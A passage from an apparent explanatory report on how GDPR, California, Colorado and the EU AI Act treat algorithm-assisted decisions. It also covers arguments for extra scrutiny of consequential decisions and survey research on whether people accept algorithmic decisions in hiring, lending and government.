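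The adopted rules still emphasize independent review, but the presumption no longer seems to require that the output agree with the outcome. The passage that Staney quotes has no such requirement, and in the rules' hiring example, the presumption applies because the decision-maker saw the score during the decision. A firm can still use a decision against the output as evidence to rebut the presumption.

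### The AI Act's exemption for minor roles

The AI Act's exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, in Article 6(3), contains a phrase very close to Colorado's: "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed, such as the wording of a finished report
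- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing the human's assessment or influencing it without proper review
- perform a preparatory task, such as translating documents before someone assesses them

Colorado's act similarly excludes tools that firms use solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. Language models can easily go beyond these uses. A résumé summary that lists the applicant's previous jobs is probably exempt, but one that adds that she "seems a weak fit" contains a recommendation.

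The two laws apply their tests at different times. A European developer assesses the system's intended role before selling it and has to document the assessment if the developer claims the exemption. A Colorado deployer has to account for what happened in a particular decision. The developer of an applicant-scoring system can't qualify for the exemption by telling customers to have a manager check the scores, because the exemption never covers profiling.

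### One vacancy under each rule

Suppose twelve people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and a manager reads the ranking, interviews all twelve and hires the applicant ranked first. The one ranked second wants to know whether the law treats her rejection as an automated decision.

Article 22 probably doesn't cover this hire, because the manager could choose anyone and had twelve interviews to go on. The SCHUFA ruling might help the applicant if she could show that the manager draws strongly on the ranking, but one hire isn't enough to show that. Her argument would be stronger if the same manager had hired the top-ranked person for 49 of the last 50 vacancies, though the manager and the software might simply be good at identifying the same people.

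In California, the manager's interviews also mean that the regulations don't cover the system, as long as she understands the ranking and analyzes it along with what she learned.

In Colorado the presumption applies because the manager saw a ranking of individuals. The adopted rules give a nearly identical hiring example, in which a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The firm can probably rebut the presumption, but only if the manager can provide evidence of her review. The October draft's version of the example concerned promotions, and according to National Law Review (2026), the presumption applied there too, even though the manager interviewed everyone and read their files.

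The table varies what the manager does. "Yes" means that the law would treat the decision as sufficiently automated.

| What the manager does | GDPR Article 22 | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires the top-ranked person and looks at nothing else | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interviews everyone, keeps notes, hires the top-ranked person | Probably not | No, if she understands and analyzes the ranking | Presumed, but the firm can probably rebut it |
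| Does the same but keeps no notes | Probably not | Same as with notes, but harder to show | Presumed, and hard to rebut |
| Decides without anyone having seen or used the ranking | No | No | No |

Disagreement with the ranking is harder to put in a table. If the manager hires the person ranked sixth of twelve, she goes against the software in rejecting the five people above him, but her rejections of the six below him still match it. Each rejection is a separate decision, so the firm might have good evidence that she decided independently if the applicant ranked first challenges the outcome, and rather less if the one ranked twelfth does.

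### What firms gain by adding a person

California's regulations give firms a reason to add a qualified reviewer, which may be what the state wants if the reviewer does the work. But once a firm concludes that its reviewer meets the three conditions, these regulations don't require it to tell applicants that a system was involved. Applicants who don't know about the ranking are unlikely to challenge the firm's conclusion that its reviewer qualifies.

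The word "solely" creates much the same incentive, but the SCHUFA ruling limits it for firms that sell scores. Adding a loan officer doesn't help a credit bureau if the officer nearly always follows the score. The bureau is better off if its clients weigh other facts and sometimes lend to people with low scores, so it now has a reason to care how they decide.

In Colorado, a firm gains nothing just by adding a person to the process. It has to be able to show what that person did. Keeping those records is easy for twelve interviews, but a recruiter who spent only two minutes on each of 300 applications would need ten hours, and the firm probably bought the ranking to save that time. Staney says of recruiting in general that firms adopted these tools to get through applicants faster, and that under the rules a lack of time now counts as a weakness in the evidence.

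The rebuttal is also awkward for the firm, which has to argue that a tool it pays for hardly mattered. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner expects most outputs to count for more than a trivial amount, since otherwise there would be little reason to use the tool. The firm also has to give notice before it uses a covered system, but the evidence that could take a decision outside the act is created only as the manager decides. A cautious firm will give the notice anyway and keep the rebuttal for disputes.

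The rule may also reward disagreement for its own sake. If decisions that go against the algorithm's output are useful evidence, a firm has some reason to want a few on file, even where the output was right.

### Whether agreement shows reliance

This was among the main disputes at the Colorado Department of Law's hearing on 26 October 2026. The draft under discussion still required the output and the outcome to agree. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants disagreed most about cases where the software and an independent reviewer reach the same result. Some wanted the standard to depend on whether the reviewer had relied on the software, while others supported a presumption for certain kinds of output.

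In written comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the draft confused correlation with causation. He reasoned that a trained reviewer who reaches the software's conclusion on her own grounds has not relied on it. Because this happens more often as the software becomes more accurate, he argued, the draft penalized accuracy. He also pointed to the statute, which requires that the output affect the outcome, not merely match it.

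Agreement between a manager and a ranking doesn't prove much about reliance, because the manager might have chosen the same person without it. To measure reliance, a firm could hide the ranking for a random half of its vacancies. Suppose managers hire the top-ranked person 40 percent of the time when they can't see the ranking and 70 percent of the time when they can. The ranking then changed who got the job in roughly 30 percent of the vacancies where managers saw it, and possibly more. The 70 percent agreement rate overstates this effect, and the firm couldn't tell by how much without the hidden half.

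But the same example supports having a presumption. Only the firm can run that experiment, or have managers write down their choices before they see the ranking. The attorney general would arrive months later, when the manager says that the ranking didn't sway her. She may believe this and be wrong. A presumption would require the firm to produce evidence that it was in a position to collect, instead of requiring the state to prove what she was thinking.

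The two sides differ mainly over the burden of proof. Crenshaw accepted that authority, understanding and independent review were the right considerations, but wanted them to replace the agreement trigger as the standard. The adopted rules leave the firm to prove them. If the rules have dropped the agreement requirement, the Chamber got the deletion it asked for, but the presumption became broader because it now also covers decisions that go against the output.

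Consumer groups thought the October draft was too lenient. EPIC, a privacy organization that commented jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, argued that deployers could use several of its provisions to evade responsibility. The emphasis on independent review does create one such loophole. Suppose that after her twelve interviews, the manager can't choose between two candidates and hires the one the software ranked higher. The firm can truthfully say that the interviews played a much larger role than the ranking, since they eliminated ten of the twelve, and her notes may well rebut the presumption. But the ranking decided the outcome for the second candidate, whom Standard 1 would probably have covered.

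## Why consequential decisions are held to a higher standard

Firms have to pay for reviewers, records and explanations, and their customers usually share the cost. Four arguments support spending this money on loan refusals but not on playlist recommendations. They concern the harm a mistake does, the firm's power over the applicant, the number of people a single flaw can reach, and whether anyone should decide about a person by predicting her conduct. All four face serious objections, and some of the arguments apply equally to a loan officer working without a computer.

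### Care in proportion to the stakes

The simplest argument is that a mistake in a consequential decision harms people more than a mistake in a trivial one. Since extra care prevents some mistakes, more care is justified when a mistake would do more harm.

American courts reason in a similar way about government decisions. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a man who had received disability benefits since 1968 lost them after a state agency concluded, mainly from medical reports, that he was no longer disabled. He could have a hearing, but only after the payments stopped, and the final decision would have taken more than a year. Eldridge argued that the hearing had to come first. The Court weighed three factors:

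- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedure wrongly deprives someone of that interest, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce the risk
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguard would take

The Court ruled against Eldridge. It had granted welfare recipients a hearing before their payments stopped, but it thought disabled workers were usually in less desperate need. It also thought a hearing would add little because written medical evidence settled most cases.

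The ruling applies to firms only by analogy, because the constitutional guarantee of due process restricts governments. A refused borrower can't invoke it against a bank. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the same textbook as *Classification*, gives a reason for the difference: governments have a monopoly over some highly consequential decisions, so people can't go to another decision maker.

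Still, the three factors reduce to a test that anyone can apply. A safeguard is worth its cost when

Δp × L > c

where Δp is the fall in the probability of an error, L is the loss that an error causes, and c is the cost of the safeguard per decision.

Lender B, which has the stricter cut-off, refuses 3,300 people, 1,600 of them wrongly. Suppose a reviewer looks at every refusal again for $50 each, corrects one wrongful refusal in ten and makes no new errors. The probability that a refusal is wrong falls by 160 / 3,300, or about 4.8 percentage points. The review costs $165,000 and corrects 160 refusals, so it pays if L is more than about $1,031.

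Whether a wrongful refusal costs that much depends on whose loss one counts. A lender that charges 10 percent on a three-year loan of $10,000 and pays 5 percent for the money earns roughly $800 before its other expenses, which is too little to justify the review. But an applicant who has to borrow elsewhere at 30 percent pays about $3,700 more over the three years. A lender that looks only at its own profit will therefore skip a worthwhile review, so this argument supports a legal duty and not just advice to lenders.

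The result depends on the assumption that the reviewer makes no new errors. If she also approves 34 of the 1,700 people the lender rightly refused, and each of those loans loses $3,000, L has to exceed about $1,669.

Real error rates are also hard to establish. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6 percent of one group of appealed decisions were reversed, while the government's preferred calculation gave an overall reversal rate of 3.3 percent. The U.S. Supreme Court gave neither figure much weight. People could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal didn't necessarily mean the agency had misjudged the evidence it originally had.

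The cost test can also work against the people it seems to protect. The Court noted that money spent on safeguards may come "out of the pockets of the deserving", since a benefits program has a limited budget. The $50 review would add only about $25 to each of the lender's 6,700 loans. A full hearing at $2,000 per refusal would add nearly $1,000, and most borrowers would reasonably object to paying that. The Court also tied its rules to the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". The test may therefore not justify the one safeguard that would have helped someone with an unusual case and a great deal to lose.

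### Power over people who can't leave

Even a lender that never made a mistake would have power over its applicants. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, define power broadly as the ability to unilaterally make decisions that affect other people's interests. They argue that using power well doesn't entitle anyone to have it. For example, being a much better investor than your friend doesn't give you the right to manage their money.

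If people are free and equal, someone who holds power over another person needs a justification for it. Private businesses usually appeal to consent, since the applicant chose to apply. But consent has to be informed, and applicants often don't know that a system is involved or can't understand how it works. Consent also has to be voluntary, which requires a reasonable alternative. Applicants may not have one if there is only one provider, if every provider uses such a system, or if the provider that doesn't is too far away. People with little money tend to have the fewest alternatives, so consent is the weakest justification for holding power over them.

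Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best justify low-stakes systems. People can turn off a playlist they dislike, but they can't reasonably go without a home. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that a decision maker needs more scrutiny when people have less choice. It also calls for more justification for imposing a burden, such as detention before trial, than for allocating an opportunity, such as a place in graduate school.

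Stone and Mittelstadt consider two alternatives to consent. The first is to rely only on reasons that no reasonable person would reject, which works better for basic rights than for details. Reasonable people can disagree, for instance, about whether saving a lender 300 bad loans justifies 800 more wrongful refusals. They are more hopeful about the second, democratic authorization, which gives everyone equal influence over the rules. Legislation on consequential decisions might be one form of it, although they don't promise that more democratic control would produce fairer outcomes.

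Stone and Mittelstadt largely accept that lenders and employers already have the right to choose their customers and staff, within laws that elected legislatures passed. They assume that existing legitimate powers need no further justification, and they give loan terms, insurance prices and the screening of job applicants as likely examples. They want justification for the new power that automation creates. When American courts adopted COMPAS, a score meant to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, its private developer, Northpointe, gained influence over who stays in jail before trial, a role no voter or legislature had given it. An outside developer that decides what counts as a "bad" loan has a similar but less dramatic power over applicants who never deal with it.

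*When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that people expect good reasons for a major decision even when they can try elsewhere. In theory, competition also limits what a firm can do, because a lender with foolish rules loses good borrowers to its rivals. Even so, few people would tolerate a lender that chose borrowers by the color of their sneakers.

If the power argument succeeds, it supports different duties from the cost test. For example, a written explanation lets the applicant see the rule and dispute it, even if it prevents no wrongful refusals.

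### One flaw repeated many times

A loan officer who misreads a certain kind of pay slip harms only her own applicants, but a program that makes the same mistake harms every applicant with that kind of pay slip until someone notices.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud among people who had claimed benefits. The system compared claimants' records with employers' records and could treat a discrepancy, or an unanswered questionnaire, as fraud. Claimants faced penalties of up to four times the disputed amount. When the state later reviewed the cases, it found that about 85 percent of the roughly 40,000 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong. An earlier review of some of these findings had found that 93 percent were wrong. Of some 22,000 findings that involved staff, about 44 percent were wrong. The two groups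 of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped, but their involvement clearly didn't make the findings reliable.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes two failures that did not depend on machine learning. In Britain, courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over about twenty years on the basis of flawed software. In a smaller case from Arkansas, an assessment for home care asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because the person was an amputee. A human making the whole decision would have seen that this was absurd, but the form had no field for a missing foot.

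Repetition by itself doesn't increase the average number of errors, though. Suppose each of 100 loan officers has a 1 percent chance of acquiring a bad habit, and a program serving all their applicants has a 1 percent chance of the same flaw. The expected number of victims is the same either way. Correcting one program is also easier than retraining 100 people.

A flawed program can harm far more people at once than a bad loan officer can. An appeals office that can handle complaints about one officer may collapse under a hundred times as many, and by then people may have lost their homes. Scale also lowers the cost of each correction for some kinds of scrutiny. If an audit costs $165,000 and uncovers a flaw behind 500 wrongful refusals, each correction costs $330, compared with $1,031 for the reviewer who reads every file. Scale is therefore a stronger argument for testing the system before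 and during its use than for reviewing each case a second time.

### When firms share a model

The damage can spread beyond one firm. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20 percent of the 8,000 applicants who would repay. If their errors were independent, the chance that all five refused the same good applicant would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so only two or three people would be refused by every lender. If all five used the same score and cut-off, they would all refuse the same 1,600 people. Real lenders fall somewhere in between, because even separate models rely on many of the same facts.

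*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites evidence that this happens in practice. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that models deployed separately by different organizations gave the same individuals the same decision. The pattern may be hard to avoid with language models. The paper also summarizes a 2026 experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, in which language models kept making similar choices in games that rewarded them for differing, while human players learned to differ.

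Firms may also lose when they share an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that hire one after the other. Each can use a shared algorithm or its own human advisor, who is less accurate but makes independent mistakes. If both use the algorithm and it underrates an excellent candidate, both are likely to miss her. With separate advisors, one firm may spot a candidate the other overlooked. Under some conditions, each firm does better by choosing the algorithm whatever the other does, yet their hires are worse overall than if both had used their advisors.

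*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts upper limits on the total welfare lost to monoculture under several standard models of error, and concludes that monoculture "is not that bad". This is a good answer to the worry about efficiency, but total welfare could stay high even if the same few people were refused everywhere.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary refusal by one firm usually doesn't wrong anyone, since the person can go to another firm. They say a person is wronged when the same arbitrary rule, or several rules learned from the same data, shuts her out of a broad range of opportunities. A firm could therefore contribute to the problem even if its model is better than the one it replaced.

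Markets might correct some of this. In the freight market simulated in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, language models at first showed extreme agreement on which carriers to hire. Prices, capacity and ratings responded to their choices, so how long the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions. Refused borrowers are less likely to benefit from such a correction, because they never get the chance to show the score was wrong by repaying the loan.

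### Deciding by prediction

Wang and colleagues dispute an assumption behind the arguments so far, that a better prediction makes a better decision. Their criticism concerns what they call predictive optimization, in which a developer uses machine learning to predict a person's future and someone makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. The term excludes programs that apply a written eligibility rule or are trained to copy human graders.

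One illustration is a fictional state that abolishes its minimum driving age and licenses anyone whom a model rates as unlikely to crash. Accidents fall at first. But wealth and neighborhood turn out to predict crashes, so the state refuses poorer teenagers more often, and some families move house to improve their scores. Applicants who are refused can't find out why. Teenagers who pass decide they must be safe drivers and start taking risks.

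From past controversies they collect seven recurring flaws, most of which are easy to see in lending:

- The decision can change the outcome. A high interest rate makes default more likely, so a prediction of default can help to bring it about.
- The developer measures a substitute for what matters. A hospital system that wanted to find patients in need predicted their health costs, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients.
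- The people in the training data differ from the people the model later judges. A lender's data leaves out the applicants it refused.
- Some of the future is unpredictable. Epic, a health technology company, claimed that its sepsis model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but an outside study found 0.63.
- When the share of people who default differs between groups, a model whose scores mean the same thing for each group can't also have equal error rates.
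- Proper explanations and appeals cost money, which eats into the savings that made automation attractive.
- People learn to raise their scores without becoming safer borrowers, for instance by opening store credit cards they don't need.

The health-cost example comes from a study by Obermeyer and colleagues. The chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* questions the usual account of that study because the health system may have wanted to reduce costs all along. If so, the measure matched the system's goal, and the problem was the goal itself.

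To test how common the flaws are, Wang and colleagues read 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible applications and studied eight of the most consequential. They report some evidence of all seven flaws in all eight applications. The evidence is weaker for credit than for criminal justice. For Upstart, their lending example, they had concrete evidence only of limits to prediction, and partial or circumstantial evidence of the other six flaws. They plausibly attribute such gaps partly to companies' secrecy, though secrecy isn't evidence that a flaw exists.

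From this they conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", so a developer should have to justify each use before critics have to prove harm. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues word the thesis a little differently, saying that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", that is, on the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers advertise.

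A more principled complaint applies even to accurate predictions. Some facts predict well but seem wrong to hold against a person. A death in the family can leave someone short of money and make her more likely to file a car insurance claim, yet many US states limit how insurers may use such events. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* connects these laws to the belief that people should suffer only for what they are responsible for. It also considers a skilled driver who pays more because other owners of red sports cars crash. She may feel that the insurer is judging her by other people's conduct, which any prediction has to rely on. Even if she installs a device that records her driving, the insurer still has to compare her with other drivers who brake and steer as she does.

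This makes it hard to say what should replace prediction. A bank that lends only to people earning over $40,000 is also predicting who will repay, and may never have tested that prediction. Written rules can serve their purpose badly, too. Johnson and Zhang, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that American housing authorities ranked veterans above households that were struggling more with rent, without making clear whether they intended this. Wang and colleagues suggest lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard. That could work for college places, but a lender would still have to decide which applicants are likely enough to repay to enter the lottery. Wang and colleagues also recommend simple formulas, which are often about as accurate as complex models. FICO chose a simple formula for its scores after finding that machine learning improved them only slightly.

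Lending is probably one of the better cases for prediction, because repayment is close to what the lender cares about. Policing is a worse one, because arrests are a poor measure of crime. Stone and Mittelstadt object separately that the focus on accuracy, fairness and efficiency could mislead people even if every flaw had a remedy. A developer might fix all seven flaws that Wang and colleagues list and claim to have earned the right to decide. Wang and colleagues would reject that claim, because they treat accuracy, fairness and efficiency as necessary but not sufficient. However, their list of seven flaws doesn't cover what else the developer would need.

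### The case against special duties for algorithms

One argument against the higher standard is that the people whom algorithms replace are often more opaque and more biased, yet most of them decide without impact assessments or independent tests. A loan officer can't say how much weight she gave to an applicant's job, accent and clothes, and may not know herself. Her decisions also vary from one day to the next. An auditor can give a model the same file twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the results. This test is unreliable with a loan officer because she may remember the file.

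Bail decisions provide some of the best evidence. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013 to predict which defendants would miss a court date if released. In their simulation, following the model could have reduced missed court dates by up to about 25 percent without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail before trial by up to about 42 percent without more missed court dates. It could have achieved these gains while also reducing racial disparities. If those results held in practice, an objection that blocked the model's use would leave many people in jail who could be released without increasing missed court dates.

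Extra duties can have the same effect in lending. Suppose that loan officers wrongly refuse 20 percent of 8,000 good applicants and that software would refuse 15 percent. If the lender keeps its officers to avoid the cost of compliance, 400 more good applicants go without loans because of a law meant to protect them. Compliance also costs small firms more per customer. A program costing $500,000 a year adds about $75 to each loan for a lender that makes 6,700 of them, and 75 cents for one that makes 670,000. The small lender may raise its prices or close, which would leave applicants with fewer options.

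This is a strong argument, but the bail study doesn't settle it. The researchers could observe missed court dates only for defendants whom judges released. They dealt with this by comparing strict and lenient judges who saw similar cases, but they still had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done. Judges may also have had legitimate aims besides preventing missed court dates. And the study was a simulation, so it couldn't show how judges would respond to the model's advice.

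Other algorithms have compared less well with people. According to Wang and colleagues, one study found that COMPAS was no more accurate than participants with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple model using two facts did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. Whether an algorithm outperforms people should therefore be tested for each system, and that testing is a form of scrutiny.

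*When is automated decision making legitimate?* also questions the comparison between software and a lone human. Banks, employers and universities rarely let one person decide without constraints. They use written criteria, files, supervisors and appeals because individuals are biased and their reasoning is hard to discern. Software often replaces these safeguards as well as the person. A borrower could tell a loan officer that her credit file was wrong, but an online form may give her no way to do so. A fair comparison would include the procedures around both the software and the loan officers.

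The argument about cost remains. According to the chapter, an insurer could pay for more careful decisions by accepting a lower profit, but a small lender in a competitive market may have little profit to give up. This is a reason to make duties grow with the number of people a system assesses, and to exempt small firms from the most expensive ones.

### Which arguments apply to human decisions too

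The cost test applies to any consequential decision, whether an officer or a program makes it. In both cases, a wrongful refusal costs the applicant $3,700 and the review is worth $50. US credit law already takes this approach in part, since a lender has to give its reasons for a refusal, at least if the applicant asks, no matter how it made the decision.

Decision-makers also have the same power whether or not they use an algorithm. An employer who picks staff on a hunch has as much control over who gets the job as one who buys a ranking of applicants. Automation adds an outside developer and rules that applicants may not know exist.

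The concerns about scale and prediction apply more specifically to algorithms. A widely used score can lead to refusals across the whole market, which no single loan officer could cause. The seven flaws are partly specific to machine learning by definition, but an officer who guesses whether someone will repay faces several of them too. For example, she doesn't learn whether the people she turned away would have repaid.

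These reasons for extra oversight apply whether or not a computer makes the decision. Suppose a lender prints its scorecard and has fifty clerks add up the points by hand, applying cut-off B without discretion. The clerks would wrongly refuse the same 1,600 people as the software, and the applicants would have the same reasons to want a review, but a law that covers only decisions by computer systems probably wouldn't apply.

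## What makes people accept or reject an algorithmic decision

Surveys can measure whether people object more to a decision when software makes it than when clerks apply the same rule by hand. They usually ask how fair, acceptable or legitimate the decision seems. A decision is legitimate if it is proper to accept it, while perceived legitimacy is whether people think it is legitimate. People can be wrong about this, but firms have reason to care about their opinion, because customers who doubt a firm's decisions may switch to a competitor.

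Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman published two of the more detailed studies in 2022, one on firms and one on governments. In both, people rated short invented cases. A computer varied the details of each case randomly and independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each detail raised or lowered the average rating.

### Decisions by firms

*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine surveys of 384 to 538 people each. The surveys covered five decisions: which advertisements someone sees, which songs an app suggests, whether a platform removes a video, who gets a job and which insurance claims an insurer pays. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" on a slider scored from −100 to +100. In an earlier test, other respondents rated hiring and insurance as the most important of the five decisions, and advertisements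 and music as the least.

When a case described only the decision, people rated the important decisions 47 points lower than the unimportant ones. Part of this gap may reflect the wording of the insurance cases rather than the importance of insurance. In those cases, the program used a prediction of how likely the policyholder was to fight the claim, and many people would object to deciding claims this way even if the predictions were perfect.

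Another survey included the outcome of each decision, such as whether the applicant got the job. A bad outcome lowered the rating by 44 points on average. Surprisingly, the drop was larger for trivial decisions (from 50 to −9) than for important ones (from 23 to −3). Martin and Waldman suggest that people expect a computer to get the easy decisions right.

In some surveys, respondents also read that the decision was based partly on the person's race and ethnicity, the day of the week, or her online activity. When the case gave no outcome or safeguard, scores were 47 points lower for race and 35 points lower for the day of the week than for online activity. A good outcome didn't make up for the use of race. Cases with good outcomes averaged 33 when none of these factors was mentioned and −34 when the program had used race.

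One of the nine surveys described human decisions instead. In that survey, using race lowered ratings by 40 points, and using the day of the week lowered them by 31. The average rating was −17, compared with −21 in the matching survey about algorithms. In these cases, at least, people cared much more about the grounds for a decision than about whether a human or a computer made it.

### What the safeguards added

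In four of the surveys, each case said that the individual was told about one of five safeguards: notice when a program made the decision, an appeal to a review board, a yearly bias audit by an outside firm, a professional hired to oversee the decision, or an impact assessment. The table shows, compared with notice, how each of the other four safeguards changed the rating. Parentheses mark differences that were not statistically significant.

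| Safeguard | Decision only | Decision and outcome | Decision and factor used | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +4.5 | +8.3 | (+1.1) | (+1.7) |
| Outside audit | −3.0 | +3.0 | (+1.4) | (+2.2) |
| Human oversight | −6.5 | (−0.4) | (−2.8) | (+0.3) |
| Impact assessment | −6.6 | −4.6 | (−1.8) | (−2.0) |

Only the appeal clearly raised ratings in more than one survey, by at most about 8 points on a 200-point scale. The audit lowered ratings in one survey and raised them by the same amount in another, so it probably had little effect. Human oversight either lowered ratings or made no clear difference. In the surveys where some cases involved race or the day of the week, no safeguard had a clear effect. Race lowered ratings by 40 to 47 points in every survey of algorithms that included it, about five times the gain from the best safeguard.

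Martin and Waldman conclude that notice and impact assessments either have no effect or reduce legitimacy. The table can't support this claim about notice, because notice is the baseline. The surveys' overall averages allow a rough comparison with cases that mentioned no safeguard. Adding a sentence about notice or another safeguard lowered the average from 26 to 19 when the case described only the decision. It raised the average from 14 to 19 when the case also gave the outcome, and from −21 to −10 when the case gave both the outcome and the factor used. Different people answered each survey, so these differences are only suggestive. Perhaps mentioning a safeguard makes people suspicious when they have no other sign of trouble, but helps once they know something has gone wrong.

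The appeal fits this pattern. Decisions with bad outcomes had an average rating of −4 when the case mentioned no safeguard and 18 when it offered an appeal. The average for good outcomes rose only from 33 to 36, presumably because someone who got the job has nothing to appeal. Even with an appeal, bad outcomes rated well below good ones.

### Decisions by governments

In *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), Waldman and Martin asked 294 people about decisions made by a computer program and 305 others about the same decisions made by a group of individuals. The decisions were which potholes a city fixes, how a state divides school funding, where police patrol, which health services Medicare or Medicaid patients receive, and who gets parole. Every case included an error rate between 10 and 50 percent.

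A decision's importance mattered less than in the study of firms. Algorithmic decisions about potholes had an average score of 2, and those about parole averaged −13. Errors mattered more than importance did. Each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the average score by about 11 points for an algorithm and about 15 for a human group, and algorithms had a clearly positive average only at the lowest error rate. Relying on data from someone's general online browsing lowered the score by 23 points for humans and 8 for algorithms.

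Waldman and Martin suggest that people may put considerable faith in machines, and warn that this faith could keep people from questioning algorithms when they need to. Respondents could also have thought that humans ought to know better. Waldman and Martin didn't ask them for their reasons.

Errors lowered ratings by about the same amount for every kind of decision. A 10-point rise in the error rate lowered the rating by 12 points for potholes and 11 for parole, although keeping the wrong person in prison does far more harm than filling the wrong pothole. These ratings don't follow the cost test, which would give the parole errors much more weight.

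Safeguards made a bigger difference here than in the study of firms. Algorithmic decisions averaged −26 when the organization neither notified citizens nor oversaw the decision, −4 when it notified them, and 9 when it hired a professional to oversee the decision. Decisions by a human group averaged −9, so people preferred them to those of an algorithm with neither safeguard, but not to those of a supervised algorithm.

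Ratings were higher with oversight than with notice, especially for the more serious decisions. The difference was 19 points for parole, 17 for policing, 13 for health services, 9 for school funding and a statistically insignificant 2 for potholes. With an overseer, ratings no longer differed significantly between the kinds of decision.

### Why the overseer helped governments but not firms

Both studies compared human oversight with notice and described oversight in nearly the same words, so neither the baseline nor the phrasing obviously explains the difference in their results. But the government cases always gave an error rate, and the firms' cases never did. Someone who has just read that a program keeps the wrong prisoner in prison 40 percent of the time can see why the program needs an overseer, while people who read the firms' cases weren't told of any problem for an overseer to solve.

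The safeguards also differed between the studies. Oversight was the strongest one in the government study, but respondents in the study of firms also saw cases with appeals and outside audits. An overseer on the company's payroll might look weak next to an independent auditor. People may also trust an overseer less when her employer profits from the decisions, though neither study tested this. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the safeguards the same and varying only the type of organization or whether the case states an error rate.

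Neither study told respondents what the overseer does, but *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) did. It asked 1,598 Americans to rate the fairness of police searches, school admissions and refugee placement on a scale from 1 to 7. The procedure scored 5.20 when an official always analyzed the case herself alongside the algorithm, and 4.84 when she usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes did her own analysis. A human working alone scored 4.89, which is not significantly different from 4.84, and an algorithm whose decision nobody could override scored 4.64.

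Respondents may have imagined either kind of official, since both could fit the description "a professional to oversee the decision". A 2025 review, *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, similarly notes that simply having human oversight may not make a system seem fairer.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked people how accurate each procedure seemed. Expected accuracy explained much of their preference for the thorough official over the human working alone, but hardly any of their dislike of the fully automated procedure. Some people evidently object to fully automated decisions even if they don't expect more mistakes from them.

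### What job seekers would choose

If people value an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when mistakes are common. A qualified applicant is three times as likely to need an appeal when a system wrongly rejects 30 percent of qualified people as when it wrongly rejects 10 percent.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this with 1,919 American job seekers. Respondents compared eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants, and which safeguards they offered.

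| Feature of the system | Increase in the probability of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after the software makes suggestions | 29 |
| A human decides among those who pass the software's screening | 26 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 percent | 29 |
| A human reviews a rejection on appeal | 16 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 13 |
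| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 13 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 7 |

The value of an appeal stayed roughly constant as errors became more common. A statistical test ruled out a change of more than 3 percentage points in either direction, and the results for the opt-out and the audit were similar. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt take this as a sign that applicants value procedure partly for its own sake, so a firm can't fully replace a right of appeal with better software. The test could not rule out that the value of human involvement depends on the error rate.

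The steady value of appeals has other possible explanations. The descriptions didn't say how well the appeals worked, and an applicant might reasonably suspect that a company with a bad screening system also runs a bad appeals process. Respondents may also have just counted the attractive features in each column without considering how they interact.

The study helps explain the weak results for oversight in the earlier study of firms. Job seekers cared a great deal about whether a human made the decision, and hiring someone to oversee an automated decision doesn't ensure that a human makes it.

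### Mortgages, jobs and prison sentences

*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 777 people in the United States, each of whom considered one situation in which either employees or software assessed a person's risk. In the mortgage cases, 73 percent found the human assessment acceptable and 46 percent the automated one. The figures were 76 and 44 percent for hiring, and 46 and 33 percent for prison sentences. The preference for human assessment did not extend to health insurance premiums, where the figures were 49 and 48 percent.

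People who favored human judgment often said that a person could look beyond the data. One pointed out that young adults, immigrants and gig workers may lack a long credit history. Others worried that an employee's prejudices or mood would affect the result, and some thought software would treat everyone equally. Many of these comments idealize either the human or the machine. Bosri and colleagues note that participants often had a limited and sometimes inaccurate idea of how automated systems work.

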